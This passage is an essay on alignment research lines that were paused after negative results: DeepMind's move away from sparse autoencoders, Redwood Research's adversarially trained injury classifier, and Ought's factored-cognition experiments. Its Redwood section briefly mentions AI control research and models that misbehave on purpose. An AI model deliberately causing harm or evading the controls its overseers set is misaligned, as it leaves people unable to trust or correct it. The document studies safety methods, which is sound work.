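This is the best example of alignment researchers stopping work on a method, because the team changed direction after the results and immediately published its reasons, citing the evidence. It kept trying to understand what happens inside models, and it said it might return to SAEs if someone made progress on their main faults.

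### Objections and the state of the method in 2026

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the harmful-intent test didn't measure how well SAEs describe a model. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce a probe that generalizes better to new data, and that the test instead examined whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few concepts. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a probe may rely on. He added that where ordinary methods outside interpretability beat SAEs, the result should lower people's hopes for interpretability as a whole.

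Another commenter pointed out that a linear probe is built to find whatever concept the labels describe, whereas an SAE searches for concepts without using labels. The model's representation of harm may differ slightly from the dataset's. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs could predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it would refuse.

These are good objections to treating the experiment as settling whether SAEs find real concepts. They are weaker objections to the team's decision about where to spend its time, because a simple probe did the job almost perfectly. The team also replied that it had relied on several failures together, and that such a large gap suggested SAEs were missing the right concepts.

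Other researchers kept working on SAEs, and so did the team in part. In late 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, that they were responding to "a surge of recent work using SAEs". Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but work less well than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

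Work from 2026 mostly fits this division. Anthropic used SAE features among its practical tools for investigating Claude Opus 4.6. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports that SAE features clearly beat ordinary dense representations at matching between some formal mathematics languages, but did worse on C++ code. A later paper disputes even the negative result on steering, claiming that SAEs can outperform simple methods there. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page about a song that the argument inspired, gives both sides.

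Doubts about the method remain. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in a synthetic test where those features were known. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) still calls SAEs a core tool, but found that two standard quality measures can get worse as an SAE trains. That supports the DeepMind team's complaint that it had learned little from improving such scores. It also means that researchers may have failed to recognise better designs.

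The broader goal also has defenders. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* responds to the shift towards pragmatic work by calling reports of the ambitious programme's death "greatly exaggerated", and cites progress on finding simpler circuits inside networks.

### Two smaller alignment projects

Redwood Research, a non-profit, tried in 2021 and 2022 to build a classifier that would never let a story generator describe someone getting hurt. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that fool the classifier and researchers then train it on those inputs. This roughly doubled the time people needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with a search tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier did no worse on ordinary text.

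But Redwood had hoped for a system with no failures that anyone could find. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), a post by dmz, reports that the project fell well short of this. Failures still turned up in random samples, and adversarial training hadn't made them rarer. Redwood didn't conclude that the method fails, because its own training choices might explain the result. It also thought it had chosen a poor task, because a classifier could miss an injury by misunderstanding the text. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but that wouldn't show researchers how to stop a model that misbehaves on purpose.

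Redwood ended the injury project and later became better known for AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are trying to cause harm. The disappointing result is a plausible reason for the change, but the post reads like advice on how to do such a project better, and other groups still use adversarial training.

Ought, another non-profit, studied factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small parts that others solve without seeing the whole. In one experiment, participants judged arguments one step at a time. Ought reported in January 2020 that participants could catch some false claims this way but often disagreed about which steps were valid. It called the method "brittle" even for arguments of one to five steps, but expected larger trees of arguments and better instructions to help.

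There was no larger follow-up of this kind. Ought later wrote that it had wrapped up the experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters. It did not say there that it stopped because of the result. Language models were also improving quickly, and they offered a cheaper way to divide up reasoning than recruiting people. Ought kept the idea of factored cognition, and when it turned Elicit into a research assistant, it described the design as an implementation of it. Asked whether anyone else was still studying factored cognition, Ought's chief operating officer, jungofthewon, replied, "Outside of Elicit, not sure."

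### Whether experiments stop work more often than proofs

An experiment can show a team how a favoured method compares with an alternative. DeepMind's researchers found that a linear probe took fewer resources than an SAE and worked better on a task they cared about, so they could switch without deciding whether SAEs were flawed in principle. A theorem gives researchers a list of premises to consider giving up. This difference would explain why Thornley's theorems led to designs with incomplete preferences, while the probe results led DeepMind's team to move to other work.

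A theorem also holds for longer than an experimental result. A perceptron whose units each receive input from too few pixels will never compute parity, but a better SAE could soon reverse the 2025 comparison. If this contrast is right, experiments stop particular teams quickly but temporarily, while theorems permanently rule out a narrow option that researchers can often avoid.

These cases give the contrast only modest support. Only in the DeepMind case did researchers clearly stop and clearly say that negative results were the reason. Redwood doubted its own result, and Ought didn't give its result as the reason for stopping. *Perceptrons* is the only case here based on theorems, but it also involved practical failures in training and competition for funding. Barnes and Christiano left debate because of a counterexample and their experience with physics puzzles, not because of a theorem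 or a controlled comparison.

Selection is a further problem, because this section includes only cases where work stopped. Many failed experiments lead to repairs, as when DeepMind's debate researchers limited the length of critiques. The groups also differ in ways unrelated to proofs. A team that trains large models has to decide every few months how to use its computers and staff, while a theorist can keep thinking about an impossibility result with few resources. The same experiment might not have stopped someone with no competing projects. A fair comparison would take all the negative results published in a given period, regardless of what followed, and count how many of the researchers were still working on the same question two years later.
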